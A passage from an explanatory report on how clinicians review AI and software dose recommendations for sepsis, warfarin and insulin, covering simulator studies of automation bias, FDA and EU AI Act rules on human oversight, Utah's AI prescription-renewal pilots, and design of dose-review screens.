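| Average change in the doctor's fluid dose | 80 ml/h | 40 ml/h |
| Average change in the doctor's vasopressor dose | 0.01 mcg/kg/min | 0.08 mcg/kg/min |

The doctors would have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations through. The paper's abstract reports a higher rejection rate, 92%, because it also counts cases in which the doctor would not have stopped the AI but would have asked for a senior opinion. The abstract compares this with 29% for safe advice, but that figure counts only the doctors who would have stopped the AI. If it also included those who would have asked for a senior opinion, it would be between 36% and 65%.

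Counting a request for help as a catch is justified only if a senior doctor is available and gets the answer right. Mistakes by senior doctors would make little difference here. Those in the study stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations themselves, and if they did equally well with the seven or so cases referred to them, about 90% of unsafe recommendations would be stopped overall. Availability is a bigger problem, particularly at night. The doctors had wanted a senior opinion for 40% of patients before they saw any advice.

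After seeing the AI's advice, junior doctors would have stopped 79% of unsafe doses, not clearly fewer than senior doctors. But they relied more on second opinions, asking for one 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior doctors.

In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about stopping the AI. This worked in 2 of 38 cases (5%), but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 1% to 18%. Both doctors who gave way were junior and had been about to stop an unsafe dose. The abstract describes the two changes of mind as changes of dose, but the nurse was arguing about whether to let the AI go ahead. The study didn't test a nurse who argued against an unsafe dose, which would be more useful on a real ward.

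### Doctors who reject a dose can still move towards it

A doctor who would stop the AI may still give a different dose because of it. Festor and colleagues measured this effect using the weight of advice from the previous section, which they call influence. It is the doctor's change in dose divided by the gap between the first dose and the AI's recommendation. A score of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it in full. If a doctor first prescribes 0.10 mcg/kg/min of noradrenaline, the AI recommends 0.50, and the doctor settles on 0.18, the influence is 0.08 ÷ 0.40 = 0.2. The influence would also be 0.2 if the AI had recommended 0.15 and the doctor had moved to 0.11, although the dose would have changed by only an eighth as much.

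Something close to this seems to have happened in the simulator. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, yet unsafe advice moved the vasopressor dose eight times as far on average. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), the final vasopressor doses of 19 of the doctors were on average 0.30 mcg/kg/min away from unsafe advice and 0.04 away from safe advice. If the doctors had moved towards the AI's dose each time, they would have covered about a fifth of the distance in both cases. This check is rough because it combines averages from two overlapping groups of doctors.

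Moving a prescription a fifth of the way towards an extreme dose can matter. Before seeing the advice, those 19 doctors typically differed from the group's average vasopressor dose by 0.04 mcg/kg/min. Unsafe advice shifted their doses by twice that on average. The 83% figure therefore overstates the protection in an open-loop system, where the patient gets the dose the doctor finally prescribes, not one that somebody either stops or allows. However, the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for a senior opinion.

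Doctors changed at least one of the two doses after 105 of the 228 recommendations, but some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. People sometimes change their minds when they reconsider a difficult decision, and the study had no comparison cases in which doctors prescribed twice without seeing any advice.

The influence score is also unreliable when the advice is close to the doctor's first dose. A doctor who changes the dose from 0.10 to 0.13 after advice of 0.11 scores 3, and if the advice equals the first dose, the formula divides by zero. Researchers should report the change in dose alongside the score.

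### Where the doctors looked

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, and the equipment worked for 19 of the 38. Only six of these 19 were senior doctors, although senior doctors made up just over half of the full group. Nagendran and colleagues measured attention by counting fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one spot.

Doctors looked more at the AI's screen when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 for safe advice. Nearly all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. Nagendran and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to detect such a difference reliably. Doctors may have looked at the explanations about a quarter more when the advice was unsafe, so the result doesn't show that they ignored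 them.

Studying these explanations more closely would not have helped doctors spot the unsafe doses, because the researchers showed the same explanations for a given patient whether the doses were safe or unsafe. The four explanations covered how much better the recommended doses were than the alternatives, the predicted change in the risk of death, the five most important pieces of patient data and the three most influential past cases.

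The doctors did not detectably look more at the chart, the monitor or the patient after unsafe advice either. This resembles automation bias, but these doctors had just examined the patient and chosen a dose. Someone who has decided on 0.10 mcg/kg/min doesn't need to reread the chart to know that something is wrong with a recommendation many times higher. Rereading the chart might be the only way to find a less extreme error, such as a dose based on an outdated blood result.

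### Do explanations help doctors reject bad doses?

An explanation can protect a patient only if the doctor reads it, notices a flaw in it and rejects the dose. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment in which non-clinicians followed advice more when it came with an explanation, but good and poor explanations had about the same effect. The participants may have taken the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of quality. Nagendran and colleagues also cite a study in which explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately poor advice from software for choosing mental health drugs.

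*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, an earlier online experiment by the Imperial group, compared the sepsis doses doctors prescribed with and without advice. Each of 86 intensive care doctors prescribed for 16 patients. They had no advice for some patients. For others, they saw the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the patient data that mattered most.

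| What the doctor saw | Fluid: average difference from doses without advice | Vasopressor: average difference from doses without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml/h | 0.04 mcg/kg/min |
| AI's doses | 90 ml/h | 0.05 mcg/kg/min |
| AI's doses with an explanation | 85 ml/h | 0.05 mcg/kg/min |

Seeing the AI's doses clearly changed what doctors prescribed, with or without an explanation, while the effect of seeing other doctors' doses could have been due to chance. Some doctors said the data listed in the explanations made no physiological sense. They had no easy way to tell whether the explanation was faulty or reflected a real pattern that doctors don't recognise.

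That experiment used a simple type of explanation and no deliberately unsafe doses. The simulator study used unsafe doses but always showed explanations, so we don't know how the doctors would have done without them. Neither experiment gives a hospital good reason to rely on explanations to catch overdoses, though a different type of explanation could work better. One that showed the inputs to the calculation, such as body weight, would at least let a doctor spot an input error.

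### Why these doctors caught so many

In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, medical students given wrong alerts prescribed 78% of the unsafe drugs, while the intensive care doctors would have allowed 17% of the unsafe doses. The doctors were more experienced, but the simulator also made their task easier in several ways.

The size of the errors probably matters most. In a pilot, specialists agreed with the researchers' safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time, so most of the unsafe doses looked unsafe to specialists. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the stopping rate. The same doctors might well have accepted a smaller error, such as a vasopressor dose 30% too high.

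They also had time. The 19 doctors with eye-tracking data averaged 5.4 minutes per patient, with no other patients waiting and no alarms from the next bed. The doctors also had to commit to a dose before seeing the AI's. Answering first did not help in the heart-sound experiment, but these doctors could base their first dose on blood pressure, test results and experience.

The doctors also had good reason to be suspicious. The researchers told them that the AI had done well on past records but that nobody had tested it on new patients. Participants in the heart-sound experiment, by contrast, were told that their AI was 96% accurate. A third of the advice in the simulator was dangerous, so a doctor who noticed one bad dose had reason to look for others. The researchers also asked after every recommendation whether the doctor would stop it, which was a reminder that some might need stopping.

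All 38 doctors worked under the same conditions, so the study can't show how much each of these contributed. A follow-up could keep the patients and doses the same but make only one recommendation in 50 unsafe, or tell half the doctors that the hospital had used the system safely for years. Either change would bring the study closer to the conditions in which a hospital would rely on review.

### About 35 safe doses stopped for each unsafe one

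The value of stopping 83% of unsafe doses depends on how rare such doses are. In the break-even formula from the first section, *d* is 83% and *f* is at most 29%. If 1% of 10,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors who behaved as they did in the simulator would stop 83 of the 100 unsafe ones and up to 2,871 of the 9,900 safe ones, or up to about 35 safe recommendations for each unsafe one. At 2%, close to the AI Clinician's rate of hazardous choices, the ratio would be up to about 17. In the simulator it was below one, because a third of the advice was unsafe.

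Review would then reduce harm only if stopping an unsafe dose prevented, on average, more than 35 times the harm caused by stopping a safe one. That condition is much easier to meet than it sounds, because stopping a safe dose doesn't necessarily harm the patient. The doctor usually gives another dose instead, and in sepsis several doses may be equally reasonable. Among the doctors with eye-tracking data, first fluid doses differed from the group average by a mean of 217 ml an hour. Given that much disagreement, it isn't surprising that doctors also disagreed with a safe recommendation 29% of the time. Some of their replacement doses may have been better.

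The harm would be greater if the software were better than the doctors on average, because the doctors would then replace many good doses with slightly worse ones. It would also be greater if stopping the AI stopped the drug. Noradrenaline wears off within minutes, so a patient who depends on it needs a replacement dose immediately.

Doctors who saw one unsafe dose in 100 would probably come to trust the system and stop fewer doses, both safe and unsafe. The standard model of signal detection gives a rough estimate of the trade-off. If the doctors could still tell safe from unsafe doses as well as before but stopped only 5% of the safe ones, they would stop 11 safe doses for each unsafe one, down from 35, but would catch only about 45% of the unsafe doses.

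### Poor advice in difficult cases

Most bad advice in sepsis is probably less dramatic than the simulator's. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of advice from a real model in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. In the records of 6,928 patients, the model's choices appeared better than the doctors' overall, but this advantage disappeared in several types of complicated case. The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians written descriptions of complicated patients. The physicians chose a combination of fluid and vasopressor treatment for the next four hours, and the researchers compared their choices with the treatments that five specialists had rated best.

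The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three forms of advice and gave no advice for one patient, to see how physicians performed without it.

| What the physician saw | Chose a best-rated treatment | Would have done so by always following the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
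| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians shown a single recommendation did far better than the AI. They also did better than physicians given no advice, but that difference could be due to chance. Their advantage over physicians shown which options to avoid is unlikely to be due to chance.

Physicians shown the AI's recommendation chose that exact treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and this increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. Many seem to have avoided a poor treatment by partly changing the AI's recommendation. When the advice was poor, they more often chose a treatment one step away from the AI's, such as the same fluid with a different level of vasopressor, although this increase could be due to chance. These neighbouring treatments were much more likely to be among the best than treatments further away.

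The benefit of moving partway depends on how far the AI's suggestion is from the best treatment. In these cases the two were often close, so a small correction was enough. A small correction to one of the Imperial group's extreme doses would still leave the patient with a dangerous dose. Six patients are too few to show how often a real model's errors are harmless.

Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that disagreement with the AI led physicians to reconsider the patient. One physician wrote that it felt as if "someone else was watching over me". Options to consider or avoid may have taken attention that the physicians needed for the case. An earlier study of 24 intensive care clinicians, described in HospiMedica's *AI-Based System to Recommend Clinical Treatments for Sepsis Patients in ICU*, also found that most accepted parts of the AI's advice and rejected others.

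### Evidence from real wards

No published study appears to have recorded what doctors did with an AI's sepsis doses while treating real patients, though Imperial College London planned one. Its researchers first ran the AI Clinician in "shadow mode", showing its output to off-duty doctors who were not treating the patients. According to the university's registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2*, the next step was to run the program live in four British intensive care units with 64 participants, counting both doctors and patients. The study was due to finish in June 2023, but the university last updated the entry in February of that year, and one copy of the record now lists the study's status as unknown.

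HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the developers of a model for timing vasopressin, a second vasopressor, also plan to use it in clinical settings.

The planned Imperial study was open only to senior registrars, fellows and consultants, which would have left out some of the reviewers who most need testing. Both doctors who deferred to the nurse in the simulator were junior. The study also excluded nurses. Festor and colleagues point out that intensive care doctors usually set a blood pressure target and let the bedside nurse adjust the drip to reach it. If an AI recommended a new rate every hour, the reviewer would often be a nurse with several other tasks. Nobody has tested how many unsafe sepsis doses nurses would stop.

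## What US and European rules require of human review

US law exempts some clinical decision support software from medical device rules if a health professional can check the basis for its advice. The EU's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI to give people the means to oversee it. Both laws deal mainly with what reviewers are able to do, not how many bad doses they catch.

### The US exemption for decision support

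The exemption dates from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency applies it. Software is not a medical device if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory tests or sensors, or patterns such as a stream of glucose readings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
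- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It is meant to let that professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

Whether software meets the independent review condition depends on what it is intended for. A company has to build a product that a doctor can check, but the Act does not require proof that doctors check it. A product could therefore meet this condition even if hardly anyone opens its explanations, as happened in the British antibiotic study.

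To make independent review possible, FDA (2026) recommends that companies state who the software is for, which inputs it needs and how they developed and tested it. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data. Flagging missing data is important for dosing because some insulin apps have counted a blank glucose reading as zero. The agency adds that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for the software's recommendations.

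The FDA can class a program as a device solely because some of these disclosures are missing. One of its examples is a program that searches a database of studies to rank depression treatments for a clinician. The decision isn't urgent, the clinician has the time and training to assess the studies, and the program shows which patient data it used. The FDA still classes it as a device because the clinician can't read the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient.

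The agency issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 to replace a 2022 version, then reissued it on 29 January to delete some leftover wording about urgent decisions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency did not seek public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. The guidance isn't binding, and companies can meet the Act's conditions in other ways.

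### One recommendation, or an urgent one

The FDA interprets "recommendations" as information and options that a professional can weigh. A list of treatments qualifies, ranked or not, but a single specific treatment instruction does not, so software that gives one legally remains a device. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition for the exemption, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. This enforcement discretion gives a company less security than the exemption itself, because the agency can change its policy without a new Act of Congress.

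A company could avoid the problem by offering several doses instead of one, but that might not help the reviewer. In the American sepsis experiment, physicians who saw two or three options did about as well as those who received no advice.

Urgency still counts against an exemption. In their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that the agency no longer considers urgency when deciding whether software gives recommendations. It now considers urgency when deciding whether a professional can review the basis for those recommendations. A program that predicts a patient's general risk of heart trouble can qualify for enforcement discretion, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

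The agency's reason is automation bias, which it defines as including both commission and omission errors. It argues that people in an emergency have too little time to consider other information. The pathology experiment partly supports this, but the medical students in Lyell and colleagues' simulation made many such errors without an emergency.

### A warfarin dose for a clinician

None of the FDA's examples involves warfarin, so applying the test to a warfarin program requires some inference. The table compares a program that suggests a dose to clinic staff with an app that calculates mealtime insulin for a patient.

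| Condition for exemption | Warfarin dose for a clinician | Insulin dose for a patient |
|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Probably met if the INR comes from the patient's record | Met if the patient types in single readings |
| Uses medical information | Met | Met |
| Gives recommendations to a health professional | Doubtful, because the program gives one dose | Not met |
| A professional can review the basis | Can be met if the decision isn't urgent | Not met |

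A single INR should count as medical information, because the FDA says a single laboratory blood glucose result does. It is less clear whether a series of INRs does. The FDA treats repeated troponin tests for heart damage over 24 hours as a pattern, but it accepts a program that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for fluids. INR tests days or weeks apart look more like the daily blood chemistry.

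Read strictly, the policy on single recommendations would seldom cover a warfarin dose, because more than one dose is usually appropriate. AuriculA suggests changes in steps of 5%. For someone on 35 mg a week, a 5% and a 10% increase differ by 1.75 mg a week, and few doctors would call one right and the other wrong.

The FDA's examples suggest that it reads the policy more generously. It would not enforce the device rules against a program that recommends one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, although doctors often have more than one reasonable choice. A warfarin company could argue that its product should be treated the same way. Showing a short range of doses, or asking the FDA, would be safer.

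The program would also have to show staff enough to check the dose, such as the recent INRs, the current dose and the rule that links them. If the rule is fixed, staff can redo the calculation by hand. A model trained on past patients can also qualify, because the FDA accepts plain-language descriptions of machine learning methods. But a general description isn't enough. In another FDA example, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails to qualify partly because it doesn't show which variables most influenced its advice.

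Software that recommended treatment for a bleeding patient with an INR of 9, however, would almost certainly be a device, because that patient needs treatment at once. The agency makes a similar distinction for the heart drug digoxin. Software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin can be exempt, but software that judges whether a patient has digoxin poisoning and recommends the antidote is a device.

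### Insulin calculators and closed-loop pumps

The insulin app is much easier to classify because the FDA describes nearly the same product, an app that calculates a patient's mealtime dose from carbohydrate, glucose before the meal and expected exercise. The FDA classes this example as a device because it is not for a health professional and because the decision is time-critical. It lists this example among the products on which it intends to focus its oversight.

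The Act's exemption covers only advice to professionals, so software that advises patients or carers would not qualify even if it showed them the formula. This holds even though a patient may know far more than any doctor about their next meal. The limit seems sensible, because nobody else checks a dose at home.

Most insulin software for hospitals is probably a device as well. The FDA treats hourly readings of oxygen and heart rate as a pattern, and LOGIC-Insulin works from glucose tests one to four hours apart. The software also gives a single insulin rate for a critically ill patient, and a wrong rate may harm the patient within hours. Urgency would also make it harder for sepsis dosing software to qualify for an exemption. Of the dosing systems in the earlier sections, the warfarin programs are among the more likely to qualify.

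Closed-loop pumps are even further from qualifying, because they act on continuous glucose readings, which the FDA calls a pattern, and deliver insulin without giving a professional anything to review. Software that only checks a glucose monitor every half hour and warns a clinician about possible hypoglycaemia is still a device, according to the FDA.

The FDA's decision support guidance covers whether software is a device. Other FDA rules, such as the special controls for particular types of device and the 2023 guidance on closed-loop technology, cover what a regulated insulin device must let its user override and how the company must train people to use it. Faulty software can still be recalled if it has a confirmation step, as happened with the Omnipod 5 app.

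### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system, disregard or override its output, and stop it. These powers are similar to those distinguished in the first section, and one can't replace another. For example, an iLet user can pause the insulin but can't choose a slightly smaller dose. If the Act covered such a pump, somebody would have to decide whether pausing is enough.

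Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and the Act names no other. During the drafting, the European Parliament cited experiments on people's trust in AI, warned that human review isn't always a feasible remedy, and asked for safe design and proper training, not just awareness. The final Act leaves out Parliament's explanation.

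Article 14 applies to dosing software only if the software meets the Act's definition of AI and is high-risk. A self-learning warfarin model fits that definition more easily than an app that divides carbohydrate by a fixed ratio. Dosing software would most likely qualify as high-risk under the rule for products, which covers AI that is itself a product under the EU safety laws listed in the Act, or a safety component of one. A design that encourages automation bias doesn't by itself make a system high-risk.

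Hospitals also have duties under the Act, which calls an organisation that uses AI a deployer. Article 26(2) requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. A hospital could not properly assign the review of an AI's insulin doses to a nurse who had never learned how the system works. But the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so when a patient doses at home, nobody has a legal duty to ensure that the reviewer is competent, and the patient depends on what the provider built into the product.

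### Can anyone prove that a reviewer was aware?

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that authorities can enforce the awareness rule. To show that automation bias affected a decision, someone usually has to know the right decision, which in many cases is unknown.

Dosing gives better evidence than most fields, but it can still be hard to tell whether a clinician relied too much on software. If a nurse accepts the 6 units of insulin an hour recommended by the software and the patient's glucose falls to 50 mg/dL, the reading suggests that the rate was too high. It doesn't show whether she relied on the software too much, because she might have chosen the same rate herself. In sepsis, it is hard to establish even that the dose was wrong, because doctors don't agree on the best treatment.

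Automation bias is much easier to prove by testing a group than by inquiring into one nurse's state of mind, as the experiments with planted errors show. A regulator could ask a provider to run a similar test before the product goes on sale, to measure how often trained users accept wrong doses on its review screen.

Another objection is that making people aware of automation bias may do little good. Warnings and training did not prevent errors in the experiments described earlier, and a provider might try to meet the rule with a paragraph in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the rule wrongly places the duty on the provider, because automation bias occurs where people use the system and depends partly on their motivation and the organisation they work for. The provider can't control how many patients a nurse has on a night shift, for example.

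Awareness of automation bias is one part of a wider duty. Providers must design systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and deployers must choose competent overseers. A review screen that hides the patient's weight could breach the provider's duty even if it carries many warnings, and a hospital that assigns the review to an untrained temporary worker could breach its own. These duties address much of the complaint about manuals but less of the complaint about working conditions, because a competent nurse can still have too little time.

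Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the EU AI Act refer to current research on automation bias. They also ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself as a risk. For dosing software, a standard that required companies to test whether reviewers catch wrong doses would do more than any duty to inform reviewers about the bias, because a company could fail the test.

### Five levels of autonomy

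Some developers now want software to act without a person approving each case. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, November 2026) proposes five levels for describing how much authority a system has. The dosing examples in the table are illustrations that do not come from the paper.

| Level | What the software does | Dosing example |
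|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Provides information | A drug reference that lists usual doses |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends an action | A warfarin program whose dose the clinician writes on a prescription |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action and carries it out once a person authorises it | Space GlucoseControl, which sets the pump after a nurse confirms the rate |
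| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts within limits, without approval of each case | A pump that adjusts background insulin |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages care and adapts what it does | A hypothetical program that runs a patient's diabetes treatment for months |

The level applies to a particular task rather than to the whole product. An insulin pump can be at A2 for meals, when the user confirms a bolus, and at A3 overnight. Separate levels are more useful than the label "semi-automatic" because a hospital or regulator can ask for different evidence about each task.

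Moving from A2 to A3 means giving up approval of each case. At A2, Liu and Liu require that approval to be explicit, informed and specific to the patient. A nurse who presses "confirm" without looking gives explicit approval, but it is hardly informed. A system classified as A2 may therefore operate at A3 in practice, without the evidence that A3 should require.

Liu and Liu want developers to state what a system may do and to justify that authority with evidence from the site where it will be used. They say staff should be able to reduce or suspend the authority when conditions change. They stress that more autonomy is optional and that A1 or A2 may remain the right autonomy level. Their scheme is a proposal with no legal force, and they call for independent tests of whether people classify the same system the same way.

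### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has started testing a move from A2 to A3. Under an agreement with the state, an AI chatbot from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions but does not calculate doses. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a licensed physician must make any dose change, and controlled drugs are excluded. A renewal can still be a dosing error if the patient's weight or kidney function has changed.

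In the first phase of Utah's pilot, a physician reviews every renewal that the AI recommends before it reaches a pharmacist. In the second, the AI can send the renewal directly to the pharmacist, who can refer it to a physician. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the original plan, in which physicians would review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

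The state has since made the first step harder. Doctronic must now reach 250 prescriptions within each group of drugs, rather than 250 across all drugs, before that group can advance, and the state must approve the move. This is an improvement, because a good record with one kind of drug is weak evidence about another. But 250 cases is still a small number. Even if none of them contained a serious error, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%, by the method described in the first section.

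Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They therefore disagreed with the AI's approval in six or seven of every 100 requests. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

About three months after the launch, an update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rated the risk from those disagreements as minor to moderate at most in the reported cases. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the office prepared for the state's medical board, describes reviewers as agreeing with the AI about as often as they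 agree with each other. That is a fair standard for a task on which doctors differ, provided the reviewers form their opinions without seeing the AI's.

If physicians see the AI's recommendation first, automation bias will raise the agreement rate. A physician who approves everything will agree with the AI every time, and that agreement then becomes an argument for removing the physician. The 98% acceptance rate in intensive care raises the same problem, but here the rate helps decide whether review continues. The state has ordered an independent evaluation, which should help. Adding some unsuitable renewals to the physicians' queue unannounced would help more, because it would show whether they were checking.

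The reporting rules are better designed than the test for advancing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report separate agreement rates for the renewals the AI accepts and those it refuses. The state can therefore tell whether the AI is too lax or too cautious, which a single rate would not show. Doctronic must also report any patient harm it learns about.

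In March 2026, 11 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to halt the pilot programme, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The board's head said he and his colleagues had learned of the pilot from the news. The Utah Department of Commerce defended the pilot in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) and promised to involve the board more in checking and overseeing such projects.

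In July, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, though Doctronic expected to fully automate the process soon. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026. The state can extend a pilot twice, by 12 months each time, but extensions aren't automatic.

*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in October that Utah had approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review. Some of the state's newer projects go beyond renewing prescriptions. Nolla Health's AI, for example, may diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. After hundreds of cases with at least 95% agreement and no missed safety stops, the company can apply to have physicians review prescriptions weekly, after the fact. Later, they would check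 a monthly sample of at least 10%.

Those checks suit acne cream, which a patient can stop using if a review a week later finds a mistake, but would not suit insulin, which can cause severe hypoglycaemia the same night. A 10% sample would also miss any given bad prescription 90% of the time. Utah seems to recognise this. Its policy is to be less willing to test AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, and it has excluded emergency care and patients who need continuous monitoring from the pilots.

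In the second phase, every renewal carries a physician's name, even if that physician never saw the request. This gives an injured patient someone to hold responsible, and the agreement preserves the patient's right to sue. It is also close to what Gaube and colleagues warn about, where a person answers for harm without having had a real chance to prevent it.

The second phase would also raise the question of whether the software is a medical device. While a physician reviews each renewal, Doctronic can at least argue that its AI only supports a professional. That argument for the decision support exemption becomes very weak once the AI sends renewals straight to a pharmacy, because no physician reviews the basis for them first. Utah's agreement can't settle the question, because it suspends only state rules. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which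 states regulate, and would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

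## How to design a dose review

Anyone who builds a review step has to decide whether reviewers can edit the recommended dose freely, edit it within limits, pass it to a second person or not change it at all. The right choice depends on how good the software is, what information the reviewer has that the software lacks, how visible an error is, how soon the patient's response reveals it and how much time there is.

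### Matching control to the dose

| | Warfarin clinic | Insulin drip in intensive care | Mealtime insulin at home | Tablets for a child in hospital | Sepsis drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software compared with people | As good or better | Closer to the glucose target | Same sum, done faster | Exact arithmetic, no judgement | Unproven |
| What the reviewer may know | Missed tablets, new drugs | Feeding is about to stop | The meal, planned exercise | The usual dose at home | Findings from examining the patient |
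| Visibility of a wrong dose | Low | Low | Low unless huge | High in tablets, lower in milligrams | High only for extreme doses |
| First feedback | Days to weeks | One to four hours | An hour or two | Often none before symptoms | Minutes for blood pressure, none on the choice of drugs |
| Time to decide | Ample | Minutes | A minute or so | Minutes | Minutes |
| Control that fits best | Editing within limits | Editing within limits, then escalation | Free editing below a hard limit | Hard limit, then escalation | Free editing by a doctor, with escalation |

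The last row is a matter of judgement, since the trials of these systems did not compare one kind of control with another.

Letting users freely edit the calculated dose makes most sense for mealtime insulin. The user knows what they are about to eat and whether they will exercise afterwards, and there is usually nobody else to ask. A hard limit can still block an extreme dose, such as 601 units.

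There is more reason to defer to warfarin software. In Sweden, doses that staff accepted did slightly better than doses they changed, and the clearest problem in New Zealand was staff giving too little to patients whose INR was already low. But staff also hear about missed tablets and new drugs, so they need some freedom to change the dose. A clinic could let them make small changes freely and ask for a reason, or a second opinion, for larger ones. If the limit for free changes were 10%, staff could change a dose of 5 mg a day by up to 0.5 mg. About half of the New Zealand overrides were no bigger than that.

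Requiring nurses to phone a doctor about large changes to recommended doses adds little work when such changes are rare. In the LOGIC-2 trial, nurses changed 0.7% of recommended insulin doses by 1 unit an hour or more. At one dose per patient every 2.3 hours, a full 20-bed unit would have about 209 recommended doses a day, so the rule would add one or two calls a day. The call is a real check only if the doctor can see the patient's data and works out a rate before hearing anyone else's.

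Nurses shouldn't have to wait for an answer before lowering an insulin rate while glucose is falling. In the Space GlucoseControl study, a rule that covered only increases would have applied to five of the 59 overrides. Such a rule would be a mistake for warfarin, because it would make underdosing easier.

Preventing users from editing doses is easiest to defend when the software gets feedback within minutes and can correct its own errors, as with a pump's background insulin. Users still need a way to stop automated delivery and a way to enter exercise before glucose starts to fall.

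*Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) proposes a similar scheme for medicines at home. It sorts tasks by how routine they are and how serious a mistake would be. When a mistake would be serious, the software may carry out a routine task if the user can immediately undo or review the action, but it must ask for confirmation before a rare one. The study tested three levels of automation with 53 people, using a system that recognises medicines and logs when people take them. The fully automatic version interrupted people less but got lower ratings for trust and autonomy.

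Their system did not calculate doses. This matters because an undo button can correct a log entry but can't remove insulin from the body. A mealtime dose therefore needs confirmation, even though the user takes one several times a day.

### What to show and when to interrupt

There is little direct evidence on screen design. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts. Most reported better prescribing, but few described the alerts in enough detail to show which features helped. The trials behind the last three principles in this table tested warnings about prescriptions, not screens that show a calculated dose.

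| Principle | Support | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Show inputs, units and the previous dose | Expert judgement, app tests, accidents | A fuller screen |
| State the total in tablets or millilitres | Expert judgement, accidents | Needs accurate product data |
| Flag unusual inputs as well as unusual doses | Expert judgement, app tests | False alarms |
| State what the software does not know | Expert judgement | Users stop reading it |
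| Ask for a reason when someone changes a dose | Trials on antibiotics, with mixed results | Extra work, empty answers |
| Keep interruptions rare | A randomised trial on drug interactions | Some errors get no warning |
| Reserve hard limits for doses that are almost never right | A randomised trial on a drug pair, a before-and-after study on doses | Delay when the rare dose is right |

Reviewers can catch a wrong entry only if they can see it. The screen should show the unit beside both the entry and the result, and the unit's name must be clear. Huckvale and colleagues found ambiguous terms in 22 of the 46 insulin apps they studied. Showing the previous dose helps reviewers who don't know what dose is normal. A nurse who has never given Septra tablets can still see that the boy took one yesterday and that the order is now for 38½.

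The previous dose can also mislead. If it was wrong, the next wrong dose looks normal, and a correct new dose looks odd if the patient has changed. The screen should therefore also show what has changed, for example "2 units an hour at 140 mg/dL, now 4 units an hour at 210".

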